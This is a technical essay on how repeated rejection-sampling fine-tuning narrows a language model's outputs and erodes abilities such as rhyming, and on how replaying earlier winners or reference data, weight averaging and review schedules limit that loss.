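*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the divergence formula, which researchers had used as an exact value, is also an upper limit. Its example is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples it draws, selection can at most choose the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact only if every possible answer is very improbable compared with 1/n², which for n = 1,000 means well below one in a million. Whole poems usually meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

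Tied scores limit narrowing in a similar way. With a verifiable reward that marks answers only as right or wrong, selection stops once all the answers are right. If 20% of a policy's answers pass the check at the start, the divergence cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, no matter how many perfect rounds follow. A learned reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so selection can continue among answers that people would find equally good.

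Meta's reward model also changed between rounds, and each new version ranked the answers somewhat differently. The rounds therefore did not all push the policy in the same direction, and the exponents do not simply multiply. Even a later reward model that favoured rhyme could only select from the poems the current policy still wrote, so it would correct the loss slowly if good rhymes had already become rare.

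Selection changes which poems are left to compete, so unrhymed poems may not keep winning 60% of the time, as the rhyme example assumes. Suppose that the best-scoring 1% of the original poems rhyme, while most other rhyming poems score badly. With a fixed reward model, perfect imitation and K = 10, those top poems would supply 63% of the winners after two rounds and nearly all of them after three, so rhyming poems could lose 60% of their first contests and still take over. The covariance rule is exact for each round, but it does not predict the next round's covariance. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) acknowledges the same limit in biology, where the Price equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection.

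The example also tracks how often a policy rhymes, whereas Meta reported that V3 had trouble composing rhyming lines. A policy that rhymes less often may still rhyme well when a user asks for it. Selection would weaken the ability itself only if poems with poor rhymes scored highest even on prompts that ask for rhymes. The covariance rule covers this case if s is the number of correct rhymes in a poem, and the relevant quantity is then the correlation between s and the score among answers to those prompts.

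## Has the loss been measured in controlled experiments?

Researchers have measured losses of this kind in translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, but not in rhyming. Lin, Tan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Meta's procedure. They published it in 2023 as *Speciality vs Generality* and renamed the paper *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* when they revised it in 2024. The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities when developers train a model on human preferences.

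### Ten rounds on a small model

Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open reproduction of Meta's first Llama model. They taught it to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it for two epochs on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

Each round's training set contained only the latest model's highest-scoring answers, as in Llama 2-Chat up to V3. Each round also continued from the previous round's weights, but it is unclear whether Meta did the same.

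The reward rose over the rounds while scores for translation and reading comprehension fell. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so an early check on those questions would have shown only improvement. Lin and colleagues plot these results but give no table of values, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

Forgetting is the most likely cause of the fall in translation scores. Selecting the highest-scoring answers can make a trait rarer only if the answers being compared differ in that trait, and ordinary chat prompts probably include few translation exercises. A change in style could also have contributed, because translation scores usually count the words an answer shares with a reference translation. A model that learns to add a friendly introduction can therefore lose points without translating any worse.

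An experiment in the first version of the paper shows that this kind of loss can occur without a reward model or self-generated data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Galactica, a 1.3-billion-parameter model built for science, on multiple-choice medical questions with known answers. They tested it on other medical questions, common-sense questions and open-ended instructions. Its performance fell most on the tasks least like its training task, and its ability to follow instructions declined significantly.

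### Which remedies kept the old abilities

Lin and colleagues used the ten-round loop to compare ways of limiting the loss.

| Remedy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Weight penalty | Adds a cost for moving the weights away from the starting checkpoint |
| Knowledge distillation | Adds a cost when the model's outputs differ from the starting model's |
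| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices |
| Pretraining replay | Mixes text from the original pretraining into the fine-tuning data |
| Weight averaging | Blends the weights from before and after training |

Most of these remedies have adjustable strength. A stronger setting usually preserves more of the old abilities but yields less reward, so a single score for each remedy would be misleading. Lin and colleagues tested the remedies at several settings and compared how much ability remained at a given level of reward.

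To test remedies that act during training, they first ran the ordinary loop until the reward levelled off. They then returned to the starting checkpoint and fine-tuned it, with the remedy added, on the highest-scoring answers from all the rounds, much as Meta did after V3. Because every remedy used the same pool of answers, comparing the remedies cannot show whether pooling itself reduced the loss of abilities.

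Weight averaging gave the best results overall. It needs no further training, because each weight in the final model is simply a mixture of two known values:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the model before preference training, and α = 1 gives the model after it. Lin and colleagues found that a suitable mixture of the two reduced the loss of abilities without lowering reward. In separate runs with PPO, a larger KL penalty also reduced forgetting, but much less effectively than averaging.

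Pretraining replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues varied the amount of replayed pretraining text from a quarter of the amount of preference-training data to four times that amount. They suggest that even the largest amount covered too little of what the model had learned. The preference-training data contained 400 million tokens, so the largest replay set had 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in the original pretraining. The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens, but its argument holds at either figure. If an ability depended on one millionth of the pretraining text, the original model would have seen 1.2 million tokens of it, and the replay set would contain about 1,600.

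This result is weak evidence about whether Meta's remedy works, because Meta used winning answers from earlier rounds, not random pretraining text. A few hundred old poems give the model many examples of rhyming, while a random sample of web pages may contain hardly any verse.

Another of their tests shows that the protection averaging gives can depend on the data used to tune it. They used an existing method, AdaMerging, to tune a separate averaging ratio for each of the model's 26 layers on reading-comprehension examples. The resulting models did poorly on common-sense questions. Ordinary averaging uses one ratio for all layers and no examples of the abilities it is meant to preserve.

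Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified mathematical model. In it, averaging two sets of weights helps when two tasks can use the same learned features and does nothing when they have none in common. The early layers of a language model hold features that almost any task needs, such as representations of words, so the theory predicts that averaging these layers will help most. In their experiments, averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Using different ratios for the early, middle and late layers improved the trade-off further.

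### Higher accuracy with less varied solutions

Lin and colleagues used a learned reward model, whose errors could have contributed to the losses they measured. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) avoided most of this problem by using a verifiable reward. The only answers it wrongly rewarded were those that reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). They first fine-tuned each model on the correct solutions supplied with the problems. In every later round they sampled 50 answers per problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the current model on them. They also ran the loop with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the wrong answers too,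 and with rounds that alternated between fine-tuning on correct answers and DPO.

The table gives pass@1, the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt. The first figure in each cell is for the model trained on the supplied solutions, and the second is for the best later round of repeated fine-tuning.

| Problems | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 72.2 | 73.4 → 77.8 | 75.4 → 78.1 |
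| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 66.4 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 21.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Pass@1 rose in all twelve cases, but some of the gains are very small. An increase of 0.6 points on MBPP means three more problems solved out of 500. The table also slightly overstates the gains, because Wu and colleagues picked the best round by its score on the test problems. Accuracy generally levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds.

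Wu and colleagues also sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral 7B after each round. They measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations used. Variety fell on all three measures, among both correct and incorrect answers.

The sampling temperature probably contributed to this fall. Wu and colleagues sampled at 0.75, and any temperature below 1 makes the more likely tokens even more likely. Selection does not fully explain the fall, because all correct answers pass the check equally. A policy that imitated them perfectly would keep the different correct solutions to a problem in the same proportions as before.

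Suppose a model begins a solution in one of two correct ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75 raises each probability to the power 1/0.75 and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 63% and 37%. A model that learns to imitate those samples starts the next round from the new split, and sampling sharpens it again. After four rounds the split is 78% to 22%, although the check gives neither beginning an advantage. Wu and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step, which can remove rare continuations.

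Wu and colleagues then asked whether training had taught the models to solve harder problems. They collected the problems that a later model solved and the first model had failed, and gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the repeated training mostly taught the models to choose correct answers that they could already produce.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak on CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The evidence from arithmetic is stronger. One GSM8K problem asks how many grams of chips a person can eat with 200 calories left for the day. Early in a DPO training run, the most probable answer was 1,050 grams, but the samples already included the correct answer, 48 grams, among several wrong ones. By the later rounds, 48 grams had become the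 most probable answer.

Repeated training also affected accuracy on problems that the models had not practised. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy on the algebra problems fell with repeated fine-tuning and when fine-tuning alternated with DPO, but rose with DPO alone. With all three methods, accuracy on the hardest level fell relative to accuracy on the easiest.

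The selection rule may have helped to widen the gap. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the rule adds every correct answer to the training set. A problem that the model solves in 45 of 50 attempts then supplies 45 examples, while one it solves twice supplies two and one it never solves supplies none. The model therefore trains mostly on problems it already solves often. Meta's rule keeps only one winning answer per prompt, so it does not have this particular bias.

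Wu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K by alternating fine-tuning and DPO. Its solutions became less varied, as in the smaller model, but its accuracy on the harder MATH problems rose. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models generalise better under this kind of training. Model size may not be the whole explanation, however, because they trained the large model with a form of LoRA and the smaller ones in full. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that LoRA limited forgetting well whenever it could learn the new task.

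### Problems solved early and failed later

A model's average accuracy can rise while it loses the ability to solve particular problems. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this by tracking individual problems, and they call the combined gains and losses "correct-set turnover". They mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images, using GRPO with verifiable rewards. They also cite earlier findings that such training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

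Qin and colleagues count a problem as mastered when all of the model's sampled answers to it are correct, usually eight of them. If M_t is the set of problems mastered at training step t, then the retention rate after a further Δ steps is

$$\text{Retention}_t = \frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

Suppose a model has mastered 200 problems at step 100. By step 150, it still masters 160 of them and has mastered 70 new ones. The total has risen to 230, but retention is only 80%, because the model no longer masters 40 of the original 200.

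GRPO gives a model little protection against such losses. When all eight answers in a group are correct, each score equals the group's average, so the reward provides no signal. Training on other problems still changes the shared weights, which can make the model less reliable on problems it has mastered. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by contrast, still adds one of the eight correct answers to the training set, so the model keeps practicing skills it has mastered as long as suitable prompts remain.

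During the first 200 steps of ordinary GRPO training, accuracy on validation problems stopped rising after about step 100, but the number of problems that the model had solved earlier and now failed kept increasing. Qin and colleagues also checked previously mastered training problems 1,275 times during a run that used their review method. In 269 of those checks (21%), the model gave a mixture of correct and incorrect answers.

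Neither observation proves that the model had become worse on those problems. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time will make at least one mistake in 22% of eight-answer checks, even if it hasn't changed. The climbing count could also occur without any change in the model if the validation answers vary by chance. If an unchanging model solves each of 100 problems half the time, there will be about 25 problems on the second check that it solved before and now fails, and about 38 on the third, while accuracy stays at about 50%.

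Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from a single checkpoint, they had the model practise a set of mastered problems again either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They counted a problem as retained only if all 16 sampled answers were correct. At the end of each delay, the model that had practised immediately retained more problems, and its lead grew with the length of the delay. Random errors affect both models alike, so they cannot easily explain the growing lead.

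The review method, ReMind, builds this practice into training:

1. When the model masters a new problem, the problem joins a queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth training step, problems from the front of the queue replace 10% of the new ones.
3. The model writes fresh answers to these problems, and training uses them like any others.
4. If all the answers are correct, the problem leaves the queue. If any are wrong, it returns to the back for another review.

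Reviewed problems make up about 2% of the training prompts, and the total number of sampled answers stays the same. The next table compares the original model with versions trained by ordinary GRPO and by GRPO with ReMind.

| Test | Original model | GRPO | GRPO with ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight image benchmarks | 57.9 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Average of six video benchmarks | 62.4 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
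| MLVU, one of the video benchmarks | 78.4 | 75.8 | 77.4 |

On MLVU, the model scored 2.6 points lower after ordinary GRPO than before training, and ReMind recovered 1.6 of those points. This drop is closer to the loss that Meta described, because the trained model did worse than an earlier version on one kind of task while its average score rose.

On the image benchmarks, ReMind also beat RePO, the best of the methods that reuse stored answers, by 2.0 points. The two methods differ in several ways, so the result does not prove that fresh answers are better than old ones. Reviewing between 1% and 10% of prompts gave better results than ordinary GRPO, but reviewing more than 2% brought no further benefit.

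The improvement is surprisingly large for so little review. If about a fifth of reviewed problems produce mixed answers, only about 0.4% of all training prompts give the model a signal to correct a lapse. Yet the average on the image benchmarks rose by 3.8 points, more than the 2.4 points that ordinary GRPO added to the original model. ReMind may help in ways other than retention, for example by changing the mix of difficulty in each batch.

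### What could reconcile the results

Dong and colleagues report better results for RAFT, which uses essentially the same loop that Lin and colleagues used. RAFT improved both the reward and other automatic measures. Their main language model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which they had first fine-tuned on 112,000 chat answers that people had preferred.

Lin and colleagues used the published RAFT code and most of its recommended settings, so the training procedure is unlikely to explain the difference. Model size may have contributed, since their model had fewer than half as many parameters. The choice of tests is a simpler explanation, because a model can score better on chat answers while getting worse at translation. Chat training does little to reward good translation.

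The type of reward also affects how far repeated selection can move a policy. If the model imitates the selected answers perfectly, one round of best-of-32 with a learned reward model can shift the policy by up to 2.5 nats, and further rounds can add to that. With a right-or-wrong check, the total shift over all rounds is at most 0.92 nats for a problem the model already solves 40% of the time, roughly the average for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K at the start of the loop. If forgetting increases with the size of the shift, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, a model should forget more in a long loop with a learned reward model and a large K.

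Fresh samples do not seem to prevent the loss when selection is this strong, although they largely did so in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In the ten-round experiment, translation and reading comprehension declined even though the answers were never more than 128 weight updates old. Lin and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of 32 answers, which pushes the model much further from where it started than keeping any correct answer, as Chen and colleagues did.

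Lin and colleagues also sampled at a different temperature, 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so their loop did not have the gradual sharpening that sampling at 0.75 produces. Repeatedly training a model on answers sampled at a low temperature can make its answers less varied even with a perfect reward model.

Results on variety also depend on the kind of prompt. Llama 2-Chat lost variety on factual prompts but not on creative ones. Wu and colleagues measured the variety of solutions to math problems with one correct answer, so their results may be a poor guide to variety in poems.

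How researchers sample the answers can also change the result. Some measure variety by comparing many answers to a single prompt, as Wu and colleagues did. Others collect one answer to each of many prompts and count the different words or phrases across all of them. A model that always wrote the same poem about the sea and the same poem about winter could score well when answers to different prompts are pooled, but would score zero when answers to the same prompt are compared.

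## Why would adding earlier winners help?

Adding earlier winners returns old prompts and old answers to the training set. The prompts alone could help considerably. Suppose, as before, that 200 of an early round's 10,000 prompts ask for verse but only 50 of a later round's 10,000 do. A model trained on both rounds' winners sees 250 poems instead of 50. The chance that its training set contains no example of a form that makes up 1% of poems drops from 61% to 8%. If training continues from the last round's weights, the old poems also give the model practice in a skill that other training might overwrite.

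The effect of the old answers depends on whether Meta kept every round's winners (the union) or only the best answer to each prompt across all rounds (the merged pool). Lin and colleagues used a union when they compared remedies.

### Training on every round's winners

Assume that every round contributes the same number of winners and that the policy learns to imitate the whole set perfectly. If w_i is the share of some kind of answer among round i's winners, its share in the policy after n rounds is

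$$p_n = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{w_1}{n}$$

When the model is trained on the winners from all n rounds so far, a kind of answer keeps at least 1/n of its share among the first round's winners, however badly it does later. Without replay, its share can shrink by a constant factor every round. Suppose a verse form is always half as common among a round's winners as in the output of the model that wrote them. After ten rounds, the form has about a thousandth of its original share without replay, and 18% of it with replay of all earlier winners.

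The next table shows the factor by which an answer's probability changes after three rounds of the idealised best-of-10 loop, with the union applied and the reward model fixed.

| Answer's place in the original policy's scores | Latest winners only | Union of all winners |
|---|---|---|
| Median | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 90th percentile | practically 0 | 1.3 |
| 99th percentile | 0.04 | 17 |
| 99.9th percentile | 368 | 136 |

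The union preserves good but not outstanding answers, but it does not preserve median ones, because the first round alone cuts their probability to 2% of its original value and the union can preserve only what remains after that round.

In the rhyme example, 40% of the original policy's poems rhyme, and an unrhymed poem beats a rhyming one 60% of the time. With the union, the share that rhymes is 35.2% after one round, 32.9% after two and 31.4% after three, compared with 26.4% after three rounds without replay. New winners make up only 1/n of the training set in round n, so that round moves the share only 1/n as far as it otherwise would. After ten rounds, the share is 26.9% with the union and 7.4% without it. The decline becomes very slow but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. After a hundred rounds, about 19% of the poems would rhyme.

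Meta made its change only after three versions, and the late start alters the result. In the example, a fourth round without replay would lower the share from 26.4% to 22.5%. If the fourth model also trains on the winners from the first three rounds, the share instead rises to 28.7%. This could look like a recovery, but the share falls again in the next round, to 27.9%.

As long as selection favors unrhymed poems, this rise cannot restore the original 40%, because the share of rhyming poems in the union cannot exceed the 35.2% among the first round's winners. A full recovery needs another cause, such as a better reward model. If a new reward model made rhyming poems win 60% of their contests, their share would rise from 26.4% to 30.3% in one round without replay. Such a change is plausible because Meta kept retraining its reward models.

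### Choosing one winner from a merged pool

A merged pool protects rhyme much less. Suppose each round adds two samples per prompt, and a rhyming poem from any round is two-thirds as likely to win as an unrhymed one. This matches the 60% win rate for unrhymed poems when a pool holds only one poem of each kind.

| Share of poems that rhyme | Latest winners only | Union of all winners | Merged pool |
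|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 35.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| After two rounds | 30.6% | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| After three rounds | 26.4% | 31.4% | 27.9% |

The older samples contain more rhymes, which helps, but a larger pool also makes selection stronger, so the reward model's bias has more effect. With a very large pool, a single round takes the original 40% to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 2}{0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3} = 30.8\%$$

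Two samples per prompt cost rhyme 4.8 percentage points in the first round. A very large pool costs it 9.2.

Even these figures are probably too favourable to the merged pool, because newer samples tend to score higher and would usually be selected over older ones. In the idealised best-of-10 loop, the third round's pool holds ten samples from each of three policies. The newest ten supply 91% of the winners, and the original policy's ten supply less than 1%. Selection from this pool is as strong as choosing the best of 1,210 samples from the original policy, compared with 1,000 when the pool contains only the newest ten.

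The merged pool has one advantage over the union if the reward model improves. A poem that lost in V1 because an early reward model scored it too low can win later, provided the developers kept the losing samples and rescored them. The union contains only samples that earlier reward models selected.

Meta also used older models' strengths in another way when training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each round's answers were usually sampled from the previous round's best checkpoint or from the checkpoint that performed best at a particular capability. If V2 rhymed better than V3, a team could generate new poems with V2 and use the current reward model to select among them.

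### Mixing in data that selection has not touched

The union slows the drift, but a constant share of unselected data can stop it. Ferbach and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their loop of user choices. If r(x) is the reward of output x, users choose it from K outputs with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^{r(x)}, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Setting e^r to 2 for rhyming poems and 3 for unrhymed ones gives the 30.8% above. After t rounds the factor is e^{t·r(x)}. Maximising the reward minus a KL penalty of weight β gives the same distribution when β = 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to lowering the penalty's weight.

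When the model trains only on the chosen outputs, the rise in expected exponentiated reward described earlier has this lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The proof that the loop converges on r* assumes a fixed reward with an upper limit, perfect imitation and unlimited samples. It also assumes that the original model has a positive probability of producing outputs with rewards close to that limit.

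Ferbach and colleagues then let a fraction q of each training set consist of chosen outputs and fill the rest with reference data. These can be real data or unselected samples from the original model. If the loop starts from the reference distribution and q is below 1/K, the policy can never move further from it than

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1-q}{1-qK}$$

Choosing one of K outputs makes no output more than K times as likely. If every output is now at most M times as likely as under the reference, then after another round the ratio is at most (1 − q) + qKM. Over repeated rounds, this bound stays below a finite limit if qK is below 1. With K = 4 and q = 20%, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely as under the reference, and the divergence stays below 1.39 nats. The expected exponentiated reward still stays above the reference level, by a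 margin that depends on how much reward varies in the reference data.

In a realistic loop with 32 samples per prompt, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the condition allows chosen outputs to make up only about 3% of the training data. But a loop can be stable with less reference data than the condition requires. In the rhyme example, if half of each training set comes from the original policy and half from the latest two-sample winners, the share of rhyming poems settles at 35.4%, even though q is just outside the permitted range.

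Ferbach and colleagues also found stability in an experiment with an image generator. In each round they generated 50,000 small pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognised with confidence. Training on only these pictures made the ten classes, such as planes, increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose before levelling off. They kept one picture in twenty, which suggests that K was 20. If so, the theorem would have covered only training sets with less than 5% chosen pictures.

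Meta's earlier winners are not reference data in this sense, because a reward model had already selected them. The oldest winners also make up a shrinking part of the training set as the union grows each round. A constant proportion of human-written examples, or of random samples from the first fine-tuned model, would be closer to reference data. Touvron and colleagues mention neither when they describe the remedy.

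### Why accumulating data works better against random errors

Another argument for keeping old data comes from research on model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training runs in which new data replaced the old data each round with runs in which it was added to the old data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a freshly initialised model then trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original stories.

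Replacing the data made the models steadily worse at predicting held-out stories. Accumulating the data kept their error stable or reduced it. The larger training set explains only part of the difference. Replacing the old stories with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one still made the models worse, though more slowly.

The team explains this with linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data generated from the previous model's line. The next table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

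| Training set in round i | Error that round i adds | Total after ten rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 1 | 10 | Grows steadily |
| Newest synthetic data only, i times as much | 1/i | 2.9 | Grows like ln n |
| All data so far, including the original | 1/i² | 1.55 | Stays below 1.65 |

When the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the total when it is added, so its random noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far. The squared error it adds is proportional to 1/i², and the sum of these terms stays below a fixed limit however many batches are added.

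This guarantee does not extend to a reward model's consistent bias. Random errors from different rounds partly cancel, but a bias against rhyme pushes the same way every time. Its steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up directly, so their total grows without limit, whereas the regression error stays bounded because its steps are squared before they are added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a loop with no reward model, so their results apply more to the accidental loss of rare forms than to a preference for unrhymed verse. In a matching result for unlimited samples, Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model stops changing if it trains on all its past versions in fixed proportions and nobody selects among the outputs. In the union, all of the average drift in the rhyme example therefore comes from selection.

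Accumulation also works less well for some kinds of model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. The models' error still rose when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender but seemed to lose smaller details such as glasses. A language model might similarly keep ordinary rhyme and lose an unusual rhyme scheme.

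*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulated synthetic data leave a model worse than real data alone would. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, and lists regular additions of new real data as a remedy alongside accumulation. Old winners can preserve information about verse that earlier models had learned, but adding to that information would require new human-written poems.

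### The StarCraft precedents

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, the better known of the two StarCraft systems that Meta cites as precedents, partly by having agents play each other. An agent that plays only against its latest version can improve while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind's paper *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock loses to a successor that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to one that favours rock again.

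Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, countered this with a league of past players. Agents periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. The main agents trained against both themselves and these copies, and played more games against the opponents that beat them most often. A smaller experiment, limited to one map and one pair of races, tested different ways of choosing opponents. Elo is a rating of playing strength. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

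| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, more often the difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

AlphaStar agents that played only against past versions forgot less but were much weaker. Playing against a mixture of past and current versions gave the best results for both forgetting and strength. This supports combining old and new material in training, but AlphaStar used past versions very differently from Meta.

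AlphaStar's current agent played against past players, so it had to find moves that beat them, and a defeat exposed a skill it had lost. Llama 2-Chat was trained to imitate its past winners. It never had to write a better poem than V1's, and training kept raising the probability of V1's wording even where the model could already do better. The cause of forgetting also differs, since a chat model has no opponent. In self-play, an agent can lose a skill because its current opponent no longer punishes the lack of it.

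Another part of AlphaStar is closer to replay. The agents first learned to imitate human games, and later training penalised them for moving away from that early policy. In the tests of human data, the penalty raised the Elo rating from 1,020 to 1,400. The penalty kept earlier behaviour in use by pulling the agent towards it, as old winners do for a chat model.

The second precedent comes from Meta's own research group, then called Facebook AI Research. In *Growing Up Together*, Synnaeve, Gehring and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play an older StarCraft game, StarCraft: Brood War. They mainly studied how to let agents begin with coarse commands and move to finer ones, and did not test whether old agents prevent forgetting. But they kept an archive of past agents, ranked new agents against it, and replaced the weakest with copies of earlier checkpoints. Agents also learned from a buffer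 of recorded games, with a correction because a slightly different policy had played them. Meta describes no such correction for its old winners.

The archive had limited space, and the team dropped the lowest-ranked agents. When a much stronger agent appeared, its descendants gradually filled the archive until all the agents had a common ancestor. A merged pool would have the same weakness, because choosing what to keep by current score can leave mostly recent material.

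### What replay costs

Older winners are usually weaker than newer ones. In the idealised best-of-10 loop without replay, the first round's winners rank on average at the 91st percentile of the original policy's scores, and the third round's at the 99.9th. A model trained on both learns from many answers that its latest version could improve on.

The old winners also reflect the errors of the reward models that selected them, and Meta trained its earliest reward models on little data. Developers could rescore the old winners and drop those that now score badly, but if the current reward model is biased against rhyme, this would remove some of the poems that replay was supposed to save.

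Training on the union also takes longer. If each round adds one equal-sized batch of winners, then over five rounds the model trains on 15 batches instead of five. Developers can avoid this by fixing the size of the training set, but that leaves less room for new winners in each round.

Replay also slows improvement. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers have a trait that the reward model rightly favours, and these answers win 60% of their contests. After three rounds, the share is 54.7% without replay and 48.9% with the union. The considerable improvement Meta reported must therefore have another source. The larger and more varied training set may have helped in ways this arithmetic leaves out, or the gains may have come from the other changes between versions.

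## How well does replay work, compared with other ways to keep earlier abilities?

In recent experiments, replay has prevented most of the loss of earlier abilities with little reduction in new learning. Few of those experiments, however, replayed the kind of material Meta did, which was answers that a reward model had selected in earlier rounds. The closest is *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026), which replayed solutions that a model had written itself and that had passed an exact check.

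Most other researchers replay unselected model-written text, the original training data or a substitute for it, or old tasks with new answers from the current model. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) replayed answers that a model had given to general prompts before training began. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used web text in place of the model's unpublished pretraining data. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mixed older image tasks into reinforcement learning.

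The table gives the loss in percentage points. The tests differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Replayed material | Experiment | Loss without replay | Loss with replay | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier correct solutions | Sheikh | 13.1 | 1.1 | Competition mathematics |
| The original model's answers to general prompts | Shi and colleagues | 28.1 | 2.4 | Five general benchmarks |
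| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | Shi and colleagues | 28.1 | 9.2 | Five general benchmarks |
| Web text | Riemer and colleagues | 15.4 | 5.4 | Six general benchmarks |
| Older tasks, partly with fresh answers | Phan and colleagues | 7.6 | None | Marking out objects in images |

None of these experiments directly tests Meta's remedy, which would require comparing a model trained only on the highest-scoring answers from the latest round with one trained on those from every round.

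### Replaying earlier winners

Sheikh began by sampling solutions to mathematics problems from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model, keeping correct ones and fine-tuning the same model on them. This amounts to one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a verifiable reward. Sheikh trained one version on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, used once each, with the same number of updates. Both versions then solved about 95% of held-out competition problems, as the base model already did.

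Next, both versions trained for 60 updates on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The version that had seen repeated solutions lost 13.1 points more than the other. When the model's own earlier solutions made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each batch had 32 examples, so two were old solutions, or about 120 in total.

A small amount of old, selected material can therefore protect an ability. The result is weaker evidence about Llama 2-Chat, because an exact check chose the solutions and no reward model could bias the choice. Sheikh also tested replay only in this gentle stage. Two harsher stages, with three times the learning rate, lowered the same model's score to 59.3% and 22.5%, and replay might need a larger share of old solutions in those stages.

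The lost ability was also easy to recover. After the harsher stage of instruction training, five updates on 160 new reasoning examples made the model almost as good as the version that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates worked equally well on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Sheikh concludes that the later training had suppressed the model's reasoning without erasing it. If training had suppressed V3's rhyming in the same way, a few hundred old poems might have been enough to restore it. The arithmetic of selection doesn't account for this kind of recovery, because it includes only the share of rhyming poems in the training set.

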